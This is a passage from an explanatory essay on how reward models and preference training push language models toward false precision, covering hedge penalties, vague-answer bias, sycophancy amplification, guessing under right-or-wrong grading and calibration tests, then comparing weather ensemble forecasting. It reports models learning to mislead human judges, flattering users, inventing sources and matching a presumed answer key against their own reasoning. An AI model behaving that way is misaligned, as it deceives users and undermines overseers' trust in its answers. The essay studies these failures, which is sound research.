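The reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies in different styles. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies would mean that raters chose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but their actual preference was slight. Short replies about capital cities may not be typical of the training data, but the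 result suggests that a reward model can greatly exaggerate a small tendency in people's choices.

The high score for plain statements matters because people take them as confident. In another experiment, 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the chatbot or look up the answer. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and just as often when it made a plain statement with no sign of certainty or doubt. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

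Early overconfidence can also do lasting harm. In a longer version of the game, participants saw complete answers and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on the chatbot. In the first 20 rounds, the chatbot sounded certain about five wrong answers for one group and doubtful about five right answers for another. In later rounds, when its wording matched its accuracy, the first group made good decisions 86% of the time and the second group 98%. The first group had also become slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

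Some of the preference for specific answers comes from raters' instructions. Goren and colleagues note that researchers working on conversational systems have often treated specificity as good in itself, because it makes a conversation more engaging, and have guided annotators to rate specific replies higher. Human and model judges in some tests of factual question answering also receive instructions to favor more specific answers. Under such rules, a rater who chooses "1823" over "the 1820s" may only be following instructions.

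Hou and colleagues observe that many other projects don't spell out what makes an answer good, especially when the raters are experts, and rely on the reward model to infer it from the raters' choices. Accuracy can then have less influence than developers intend. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared people's overall scores for answers with their ratings of particular errors. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the overall score, but had much less weight than some other faults. The researchers also suspect that raters' quick first impressions of an answer affected how they judged its errors.

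### How reward models treat stated doubt

More recent reward models also penalize hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models. Three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and one from the Allen Institute for AI were at or near the top of a public leaderboard. The fifth was the older OpenAssistant model.

The researchers began with the ranking that an unbiased reward model should give if it is capable of judging the task:

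r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

A correct answer stated plainly should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged incorrect answer, and an incorrect answer stated plainly. If villagers built a mill in 1823, for example, "1823" should score above "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it was 1823", which should score above a hedged "1831", with a plain "1831" last. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks them in the same order.

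The test questions covered common sense, mathematics and general knowledge. For each one, the researchers compared a direct answer ("The answer is...") with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, which reverses the last step of the ranking. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not.

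The models also preferred direct answers when the answers were correct, as they should under the ideal ranking. A hedge therefore lowers the score whether the answer is right or wrong, so an assistant that is only 30% sure of "1823" can expect a higher score if it leaves out its doubt. Under the ideal ranking, leaving it out would be risky, because the assistant would lose points if the year was wrong.

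Fein and colleagues also labelled answers as "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and checked whether each reward model's preferred label tracked its ability to pick the right answer. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the best model, one of Skywork's, scored 0.35. The other Skywork models scored 0.18 and 0.07, the Allen Institute's model scored 0.27, and OpenAssistant's scored almost 0. The tests covered only questions with verifiable answers, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended advice.

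This experiment was based on an earlier one in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), in which Leng, Huang and colleagues used numbers instead of words. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. They told the reward models that each answer would end with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then gave some answers a random score from 7 to 10 and others a random score from 0 to 3, regardless of quality.

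The researchers compared the better and worse answers first without confidence scores, and then with a low score on the better answer and a high score on the worse one. They also compared two copies of the same answer, one with a high score and one with a low score. The results below are for ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, an assistant trained by direct preference optimization, which can also serve as a reward model:

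| Test | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the better answer, with no confidence scores | 92% | 75% |
| Preferred the better answer when it had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence | 41% | 64% |
| Preferred high confidence when the two answers were identical | 87–97% | 59–60% |

The range in the last row covers two tests, one with the better answers and one with the worse answers. Preferring high confidence is reasonable only when the answer is good, but ArmoRM preferred it at least 87% of the time in both tests. A number at the end of an answer often affected its preference more than the answer itself did. Tulu 2 DPO was much less affected, so the strength of this bias varies considerably between models.

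Some penalties for hedging are deliberate. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images, in which the reward depends on differences between the claims in two captions. A model could try to exploit this reward by adding "possibly" or "appears" to every claim. To prevent that, the method allows a number of hedges that depends on the caption's length and reduces the reward by about 10% for each extra one. Five extra hedges cut it by 39%. This is a fair response to hedges that a model adds to every claim, since they don't help a reader tell which claims are doubtful. But the penalty counts hedges without checking whether each one is justified, so an honest caption for an unclear image could also receive a lower reward.

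### A preference for vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues found evidence that reward models favor vague answers over specific ones, though a penalty on doubt might suggest the reverse. A vague answer, in their sense, makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example, a specific answer about the benefits of exercise is that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A vague one is that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being.

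To separate vagueness from length and other features, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to be more general, then rewrite that vague version to be more concrete at about the same length. Comparing these two rewrites, instead of the vague version and the original, reduced the risk that a reward model was reacting to a side effect of rewriting. They did this for 100 questions, nearly all about research on language technology.

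Four reward models preferred the vague answer about 61% of the time, considerably more often than people did. They disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs, so their agreement was no better than chance. When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also favoured vague answers more than people did.

In one case, the question was how researchers had studied ways for computers to ask clarifying questions. The specific answer discussed particular kinds of models and how to train them. The vague answer covered headings such as data, evaluation, applications and challenges, with little detail on each. Most of the human judges preferred the specific answer, but the reward model preferred the vague one.

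The comparison with people warrants caution. The human judges were three of the researchers, because the questions required expert knowledge. They agreed with one another fairly well, but their knowledge of the subject may have made them unusually hard to satisfy with a broad overview. Ordinary users might have liked the vague answers more. The study used paid participants from outside the project to judge its other features, such as length and jargon.

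It isn't clear why reward models prefer vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters may penalize them less. The models' training data may be another reason. All four were trained on a Skywork collection that includes the dataset from *OffsetBias* (2024). *OffsetBias* identified a "concreteness bias" in model judges, a tendency to give more credit to answers with specific details, figures and cited authorities, and introduced its dataset to counteract such biases. A reward model trained on examples where the more concrete answer is worse might learn to score concrete details lower in general.

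This can't be the whole explanation, since it would not obviously apply to the three assistants, but it may help explain why other researchers report a bias in the opposite direction. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a "specificity bias" in which model judges prefer specific information even when general information is more relevant. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for concreteness bias, among others, and limits differences in length so that a judge's preference for long answers doesn't distort the result.

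*OffsetBias* also describes a bias that leads directly to invented detail. If a user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text, a good assistant will ask for it or say it can't tell what the user means. Some model judges instead prefer an answer that summarizes an imaginary text. Such an answer may look helpful and complete, but nothing in it has any evidence.

### Why a preference for detail can push either way

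A reward model can penalize hedges and still favor vague answers, because hedges contain recognizable phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" that vague answers don't need. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced the penalty for hedges by removing a single pattern from the reward models' internal activity, which suggests that much of the penalty is a fairly simple reaction to such phrases. A vague answer like "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" contains none of these phrases, sounds entirely confident, and is hard to fault.

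An invented example shows how one score could combine both biases. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for each aspect of a subject an answer mentions and subtracts two points for a hedge. An answer that explains one benefit of exercise in depth gets 0.5 points, or −1.5 if it contains a hedge. A vague answer that mentions five benefits gets 2.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that raters will choose the vague answer over the specific one 88% of the time, and over the hedged specific one 98% of the time. Fein's study and Bharadwaj's tested different reward models, so neither shows that one model has both biases, though nothing in the training method rules it out. *BiasReducer* (2026) treats confidence, hedging, length and verbosity as separate biases for a similar reason.

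Evidence that users want detail doesn't show which bias will be stronger, partly because "detail" can mean several things. When Zhao and colleagues studied 100 comparisons that were hard for the models, voters commonly complained that answers lacked detail, meaning that they gave only headlines and left out mechanisms, examples and figures. A reward model that learned this preference for depth would penalize vague answers.

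Detail can also mean exact facts. In one test, Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, hiding citations so they couldn't affect the votes. Users preferred the version with search for factual questions, which the researchers attribute to its precise figures, dates and names. But answers based on a web search are also more likely to be correct and up to date, so users may have been rewarding accuracy as much as precision.

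Often, though, a more detailed answer is just a longer one. Longer answers tended to win on Search Arena, with a coefficient of 0.334 across all questions. The preference was less than half as strong for factual questions (0.156), where an exact but unsupported answer is most tempting. A reward model that learned to favor length from the whole collection could therefore favor it too strongly on factual questions. It might then reward invented details, but it could equally reward an extra paragraph of generalities.

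The comparison most relevant to false precision is between "1823" and "the 1820s", with no hedge in either. Fein, Leng and their colleagues varied expressions of confidence while keeping the answer the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues varied how specific the answers were, but their vague answers also covered more topics. "The 1820s" covers no more topics than "1823", and it is a clear, checkable answer. A reward model could therefore score "1823" above "the 1820s" and still score a vague overview above an in-depth explanation.

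Trying to correct one bias in a reward model can create another. Older reward models tended to favor long answers, so developers selected training data to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues tested newer models on school mathematics problems and found that several had overcorrected, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

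## How training turns a preference into invented detail

Preference training can turn a modest preference for exact answers into a strong tendency to give them. Suppose that before this training, a model asked about the village mill outputs "1823" 20% of the time and "the 1820s" 80% of the time, and the reward model scores "1823" one point higher. Training could raise the share of "1823" to 65% without giving the model any new information about the mill.

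### The tilting formula

Preference training usually has two goals. It favors answers with high scores, and it keeps the model close to its starting point, because a model that drifts too far can end up writing odd text that happens to score well. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, give the standard formula for the best possible balance between the two:

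new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

- The original probability is how often the model gave that answer before preference training.
- The reward is the reward model's score for the answer.
- β is a positive number that sets the cost of moving away from the original model. A smaller β means stronger training.
- exp is the exponential function, so exp(1) is about 2.7 and exp(2) is about 7.4.
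- Z is the sum of original probability × exp(reward / β) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

Only differences between scores matter, so we can give "the 1820s" a score of 0 and "1823" a score of 1. If β is 0.5, then exp(reward / β) is 7.4 for the year and 1 for the decade. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 0.2 × 7.4 = 1.48 for the year and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the decade. Z is their sum, 2.28, so the year's new probability is 1.48 / 2.28, or about 65%.

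The model's evidence has not changed. "1823" still has a 70% chance of being wrong, and "the 1820s" a 20% chance. Before training, the model was wrong 30% of the time (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20%). After training, it is wrong about 52% of the time, because it gives the riskier answer more often. Stronger training makes this worse:

| β | Share of "1823" | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
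| Before training | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 29% | 35% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 67% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point gap means that about 73 out of 100 raters preferred the year, or odds of 2.7 to 1. Training with a β of 1 multiplies the model's odds of saying "1823" by 2.7. A β of 0.5 multiplies them by 2.7 squared, or 7.4. A slight preference can therefore have as much effect as a strong one if β is small enough. If only 55 out of 100 raters preferred the year, the gap would be 0.2 points, but a β of 0.1 would still bring the year's share to 65%.

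Training can also make a model more careful, by the same arithmetic. If raters preferred the decade by one point and β was 0.5, the share of answers giving the year would fall to about 3% and the error rate to about 22%.

The example also assumes that the model always names the most likely year, which keeps its error rate low. Models don't always do this. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts. If the model instead chose each year in proportion to its probability given the evidence, 88% of its exact answers would be wrong. Training with a β of 0.5 would then raise its overall error rate from 34% to 64%, because a reward model that can't distinguish right years from wrong ones gives every year the same bonus.

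Real training only approximates the formula, but Yuan and colleagues found the kind of drift it predicts. They trained models on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums, sometimes giving more weight to answers with more votes. With stronger weighting, the models fit people's votes better but became worse at predicting the answers people write. Someone asked about the mill might write "sometime in the 1820s, I think" and still vote for an answer that gives the year.

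### What the analysis of sycophancy proves

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to explain sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. (They write β the other way up, so a larger β means stronger training in their paper.) Their central theorem applies to any behavior that can be scored in an answer within fixed limits. In the notation used here, it is:

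change in how often the behavior occurs = Cov(behavior, exp(reward / β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, measured over the original model's answers. It is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, so by the theorem, training makes a behavior more common exactly when answers with that behavior tend to have a higher exp(reward / β). In the mill example, the covariance for naming an exact year is 1.02. Dividing by 2.28 gives a rise of 45 percentage points, from 20% to 65%.

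The size of the rise also depends on how often the original model gave the same answer. If it had said "1823" only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to just 7%. Shapira and colleagues note that training has little to amplify when the model's own knowledge already settles the question.

Weak and strong training can push in opposite directions. Under weak training, what matters is the average score of each kind of answer. Under strong training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average, because the formula raises them exponentially. Suppose raters slightly dislike a bare "1823", but love the 1% of answers that add an invented source:

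| Answer | Score | Original share | Share when β = 2 | Share when β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The 1820s" | 0 | 80% | 81% | 16% |
| "1823" | −0.5 | 19% | 15% | 1% |
| "1823, according to the parish accounts" (which don't exist) | 3 | 1% | 5% | 82% |

The average score for naming the year is below zero, so weak training makes exact years slightly less common. But strong training makes the invented source the model's usual answer, and a developer who tested only a lightly trained version would miss this problem.

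Shapira and colleagues also trace the bias in the scores to the raters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average score gap between two kinds of answer depends only on comparisons between one kind and the other. In the mill example, those comparisons are between a year and a decade, so a rater's choice between "1823" and "1831" doesn't affect how years score against decades in general.

Raters can also prefer the year in most comparisons without giving it a higher average score. Suppose they prefer the year by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons, but prefer the decade by 99 to 1 in a tenth, where the year is obviously absurd. The large margin in the tenth comparison outweighs the small margins in the other nine, so the decade gets the higher average. A few cases where raters can see that an exact answer is wrong could therefore do a lot to protect a reward model, at least when training is weak.

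To see how common the bias is in practice, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed had the higher average score. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

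The mathematics also applies to specificity, since giving an answer more specific than the model's evidence supports is a behavior that one can score. The experimental results don't extend that far, because Shapira and colleagues did not compare scores for answers that give a year and answers that give a decade. Reward models are biased toward both confident and vague answers, so it is unclear which kind they would score higher. Training will produce more unsupported exact answers if the reward model scores them higher, but someone still has to measure whether it does.

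False precision is also harder to detect than sycophancy. When a user states a wrong belief, it appears in the conversation, so a rater or a program can check whether the reply endorses it. But whether "1823" is a good answer depends on whether the model has strong evidence for that year, which the text doesn't show. A reward model that scores only the text therefore can't penalize the unsupported answer without also penalizing the supported one.

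### Right-or-wrong grading

Models can also learn to guess without any human preference for exact answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores less than abstaining and may score more. A model that answers "1823" with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points, and a random guess at someone's birthday is worth about 1/365 of a point.

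A coarse answer such as "the 1820s" is worth 0.8 points, more than the exact year, if the grader accepts it, but nothing if the grader requires a year. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams by writing "September 30" when they know only that something happened in autumn.

Suppose two models are tested on 100 questions. Both can reliably answer 60, and on each of the other 40 their best guess has a 30% chance of being right. The first model answers the 60 and outputs "I don't know" for the rest, so it scores 60 and makes no errors. The second model guesses on the rest and scores about 72, with about 28 errors. A developer who looks only at the score will choose the second model.

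Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the other, WildBench, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer with invented content. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, which would remove that incentive.

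Developers use test scores from this kind of grading to compare versions of a model. They also train models directly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, rewarding the model when it is correct.

Grading with an answer key encourages different guesses than rating by preference does. With a key, only the correct year earns the point, so a model scores best by giving its most probable answer. Raters who can't check the date may be just as pleased with a year the model has no evidence for. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore explain why a model answers "1823" when it should answer "the 1820s", but it doesn't explain an invented parish record as well, because the record earns no extra points.

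### Evidence that training makes wrong answers convincing

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had models answer questions about long stories and write computer programs, both before and after preference training. The researchers could check the answers automatically, and they also recruited people to judge them. To see how convincing the wrong answers were, they counted how often people accepted them on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They concluded that training made the models better at persuading people but no better at the tasks.

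Other researchers who had planned to build on this work later found problems in its code. The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens (words or parts of words), which usually removed the information the model needed. The reward models weren't given the story, so they had no way to check the answers and arguments they scored. When the researchers repeated the training, the models picked the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question was. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

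The critics then reran one of the story experiments with the full stories, a model that could read longer texts, and step-by-step reasoning. This time the model's accuracy rose along with its reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text can't fully explain the original result. The choice of model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning may also have mattered. The critics did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the other experiments.

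Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly cuts long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They said they had deliberately withheld the stories from one of the reward models to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They accepted that it is debatable whether the deception was unintended, but stood by their conclusion.

The critics are right that this was not normal training, and the paper didn't mention that the reward models lacked the stories, so it is poor evidence of how much ordinary preference training misleads people. But the reply fairly points out that raters often judge answers without seeing the evidence. The accidental set-up also resembles the mill question quite closely, because the model lacked the information it needed, had to answer anyway, and was scored by a reward model that couldn't check what it said. A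 model in that position can raise its score only by sounding more convincing.

A better-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. As Shapira and colleagues summarize it, OpenAI's explanation was that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

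A user can click thumbs-up as soon as an exact date appears and find out only much later that it is wrong. Critics of Wen's study also distinguish user ratings from the judgments of paid raters, who follow instructions and may have time to check. But the GPT-4o update concerned flattery, and OpenAI diagnosed the problem after the event. Its account shows that a developer can give user ratings too much weight without noticing before release, but not that the ratings made the model's dates or figures more exact.

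### How often current models are too precise

False precision can be measured most clearly when models give numerical ranges. In a forecasting test, Qin and Andriushchenko asked models for ranges that would contain the true value 90% of the time, and none of the models reached that rate. For most models, the ranges contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was over 100,000.

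Models do much worse on obscure statistics. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality, pay and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. They chose figures unlikely to appear in any published source. The models' 95% ranges contained the truth only 9–44% of the time. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%. Letting the models reason for longer made their ranges somewhat wider, but the ranges did not contain the truth significantly more often.

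*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on older models. It asked them for 178 statistics, such as the average funding raised by companies of a certain kind, each as a full probability distribution. On average, most models' estimates were no more accurate than an estimate from five randomly chosen examples, such as five companies. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a narrow distribution was not a reliable sign of a good estimate.

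The newest models still have this problem when they have data to work with. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on data analysis. Each task included a story, a table of data, and a question about cause and effect. The researchers generated the data from hidden equations, so they knew the true answers. The models' 95% ranges contained the true answer too rarely on both the realistic exam and a harder one. Ranges were the weakest area for every model, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

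About three quarters of the ranges that missed the true value were clear cases of false precision, because they were centered in the right place but too narrow. In one task, the true effect was −0.121, and the eight leading models' estimates were off by only about 9%, but every one of those models gave a range that missed the true value in all three attempts.

A model can give a wide range and still miss the true value. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, asked eight models to predict how well various algorithms would perform. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true ones, but seven of the eight models still did worse than ranges chosen at random, which contained the truth 36.5% of the time. GPT-5's ranges contained it 15.4% of the time and Gemini 3's 13.0%. The ranges were in the wrong place, so the models would have needed either much wider ranges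 or better estimates.

Leban and colleagues also tested whether models abstain when they should. They included some questions that could not be answered from the data and told the models how to say so. Even models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

In one example, farmers decide whether to irrigate based partly on a subsidy and partly on how easily water drains through their soil. Drainage also affects erosion, but nobody has measured drainage, so the data can't show how much irrigation increases erosion on the average farm. At most, researchers can use the subsidy to estimate the effect on farms where it changed the farmer's decision. In all three attempts, seven of the twelve models treated the average effect as something the data could show. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly recognized every time that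 the data couldn't show it.

Kimi K2.6's written reasoning on this question supports the argument about grading. The model correctly concluded that the subsidy might not reveal the average effect. It then guessed that the question came from a course or dataset with a different expected answer, and gave that answer. One example can't show how common this is, but this behavior is what one would expect from a model whose training rewarded matching an answer key.

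The two kinds of false precision don't always occur together. GPT-6 Astra claimed that an unanswerable question was answerable only twice across both exams and all three attempts, but it came fourth on the harder exam because its ranges were poor. GPT-5.5 often abstained on questions it could have answered. Assistants may do worse in ordinary conversation, where nobody tells them that "the data can't show this" is an acceptable answer.

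Good evidence on invented citations is scarcer. Error rates in the 13-model test mentioned earlier varied so widely that a single figure for current assistants would be falsely precise.

### Separating the causes

All of these measurements show that finished models are too precise, but not which part of training is responsible. The models have been through pretraining, preference training and often training on problems with checkable answers, any of which could contribute. Kalai and colleagues show, for example, that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone.

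*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that preference training directly causes confident invention, because raters reward fluent, complete answers. In one of its examples, an assistant said it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo, then admitted that it had no access to the time. The paper's explanation is plausible, but the example fits other explanations equally well. The assistant could have learned to state times from ordinary text, where people who state the time usually know it, or from tests that gave no credit for "I don't know".

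Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning is more informative. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The added miscalibration therefore didn't come from pretraining. But the results don't show whether it came from human preferences or another part of the later training, and choosing between four given options is different from deciding whether to name a year or a decade.

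Another useful comparison is between what a model says and the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Epstein and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini on rough estimation questions, where the answer was a power of ten. They first asked the model for a range directly, then built one from the probabilities it gave to each possible answer:

| Confidence requested | Coverage of the ranges the model stated | Coverage of ranges built from its probabilities |
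|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Asking for more confidence barely changed the coverage of the stated ranges. Ranges built from the model's probabilities came much closer to the target, so the model had information about its own uncertainty that its stated ranges did not reflect. This would fit with training having changed the model's answers more than the information behind them, as in the mill example. But the researchers did not test the model before preference training, so the gap may have already existed. They also tested only one small model this way, because the other companies' systems did not reveal enough of the probabilities.

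Experiments by Shapira and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues come closest to isolating preferences as a cause. Shapira's team used the same model throughout and varied only how strongly they selected for reward. Yuan's team varied only the weight of each training answer, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. Both found that preferences changed what models say, but neither measured false precision.

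A direct test would start with one model and questions for which researchers know how much evidence the model has. They would train one copy with a reward model that favors exact years over decades, and another with a reward model that scores both equally, keeping everything else the same. If the first copy named more unsupported years and its knowledge hadn't changed, the preference would be the cause. Repeating the test with ordinary preference data would show whether raters' actual choices are biased enough to cause the same effect.

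## Weather forecasting's move from the single run to the ensemble

Weather models offer a cleaner test of how scoring affects precision, because researchers know which formula they trained each model on and can compare its forecasts with the actual weather a few days later. Weather models are also prone to false precision, because a simulation of next Thursday's weather produces exact figures for every town, however uncertain the weather is.

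### How forecasters make an ensemble

A forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, based on observations. A computer model then calculates how that state will change. A single run does this once. But observations have gaps and errors, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error at the start can become a large one within days. An ensemble shows how much difference such errors could make. The Met Office's *Understanding ensemble forecasting*, a guide from the United Kingdom's national weather service, describes a process that works roughly like this:

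1. Forecasters take their best estimate of current conditions, which they call the analysis.
2. They make many slightly different copies of it. The changes, called perturbations, are about as large as the likely errors in the observations. The Met Office makes 17 changed copies and keeps the original, which gives 18 starting points.
3. They run the model from each starting point. They also make small random changes to the model itself, because its equations only approximate the real atmosphere.
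4. They count the results. If 6 of 24 members produce more than 5 mm of rain in a town, the estimated chance of that much rain is 25%.

The run from the original analysis is called the control. All the members begin nearly alike and then drift apart. If they are still similar after five days, forecasters can be fairly confident about the fifth day, and if they differ widely, the forecast is uncertain.

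The user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces global forecasts for national weather services, warns against waiting a few hours and then relying on the ensemble member that has matched the weather so far. According to ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products*, a member's performance in the first 12 hours has little to do with its skill after 48 hours.

The count is only a rough probability. If the perturbations are too small, for example, the members will be too similar and the forecast will be overconfident. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, explain that the spread of a well-calibrated ensemble's members should match the typical error of their average over many forecasts. The Met Office compares its past forecasts with what happened and adjusts the raw counts accordingly.

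### A snow forecast

Suppose an ensemble has 50 members, and 15 of them show more than 10 cm of snow in a town on Thursday. The single run shows 22 cm. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that 30 members show no snow because the storm misses the town, 5 show 4 cm, and the 15 snowiest all show 22 cm. A forecaster could present this in several ways:

| Presentation | What the reader sees | What the reader would conclude |
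|---|---|---|
| Single run | "22 cm" | Heavy snow is coming |
| Probability | "30% chance of more than 10 cm" | Heavy snow is a real risk, but it probably won't happen |
| Average of the members | "7 cm" | Moderate snow is coming |
| Most common result | "No snow" | There is nothing to prepare for |

The single run shows a possible outcome, and 15 ensemble members show similar snowfall. But the other 35 show little or no snow, and a reader who sees only "22 cm" can't know that. If the snow does arrive, the single run will look excellent and the 30% forecast will look too cautious, even if 30% was the right probability.

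The probability also omits that heavy snow would probably mean about 22 cm and that the most likely amount is zero. But it lets people with different needs make different decisions, whereas the single run would show them all the same 22 cm. The Met Office's *Decision making* advises users to choose the probability at which they will act by weighing missed warnings against false alarms. A road crew that can spread salt cheaply might act at 20%, while a school that would have to close for the day might wait for 60%.

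*30 years Exploiting Ensemble Weather Forecasts at the Met Office* (Mylne, 2025) describes the forecasts for the snowstorm that hit the United Kingdom on March 1, 2018. Three days ahead, the Met Office's ensemble clearly indicated heavy snow showers near the northeastern coasts, but its members varied greatly over southwestern England. The Met Office gave the southwest a yellow warning, its lowest level, because a severe event there was possible but unlikely. It raised the warning to red, the highest level, as the uncertainty shrank. A single run would have given a snowfall figure for each region without showing that the northeastern figure was much more reliable.

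### Why a single run looks so exact

ECMWF's main model calculates the weather at grid points about 9 km apart across the globe. It uses the same grid for every day of the forecast, so the map for day ten is as detailed as tomorrow's. That detail comes from the model's equations, which are good at producing realistic storms with sharp fronts and narrow bands of rain, rather than from evidence about which towns will be under those bands.

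*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) explains that small features are generally harder to predict than large ones, especially further ahead. A ten-day forecast may therefore be right that a storm will cross the country but wrong about nearly everything smaller. This resembles the assistant that gave the correct year of Mark Bils's birth but a different day each time, except that a weather map shows the reliable and unreliable parts together.

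Averaging the members causes the opposite problem. If each member forecasts a narrow band of heavy snow in a slightly different place, their average is a wide area of light snow. The average is a useful summary, and its typical error is usually smaller than a single member's. But it is smoother than any weather that could occur, because it spreads the snow over all the places where the members put the band.

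The average for the town is 7 cm, an amount that none of the 50 ensemble members shows. Replacing 22 cm with 7 cm, unlike changing "1823" to "the 1820s", also leaves the answer looking just as exact.

### How squared error blurs a forecast

In the past few years, developers have built AI weather models that learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They trained the first generation to minimize squared error, which is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, multiplied by itself. A forecast that is off by 20 cm therefore counts four times as much as one that is off by 10 cm.

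Suppose the ensemble's probabilities for the town are right. A model that must give one figure would have an average squared error of about 323 if it forecast 22 cm, 147 if it forecast no snow, and 98 if it forecast 7 cm. No other figure has a lower error than 7 cm, because 7 cm is the ensemble's average and the average always minimizes squared error. A well-trained model scored this way will therefore learn to forecast an amount of snow that is not among the likely outcomes. Under the right-or-wrong grading common in tests of language models, the best forecast would be "no snow", the most probable result.

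If the model produced realistic forecasts by selecting one of the 50 members at random each time, its average squared error would be about 196, exactly twice the error of always forecasting 7 cm. Meteorologists call the general problem the double penalty. A forecast with the right storm in the wrong place loses points both where the storm occurred and where it was forecast, whereas a forecast with no storm loses points only where the storm occurred.

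Subich and colleagues show how much blurring to expect. They measure the weather on a scale where its average is 0 and its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, is 1. The forecast also has an average of 0. Its standard deviation is σ, and its correlation with the real weather is ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Then:

expected squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The expected squared error is smallest when σ, the forecast's variability relative to that of real weather, equals ρ, the correlation between the two. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast varies only half as much as real weather and has an expected error of 0.75. A forecast with the same correlation that varies as much as real weather has an expected error of 1, no better than forecasting the long-term average every day.

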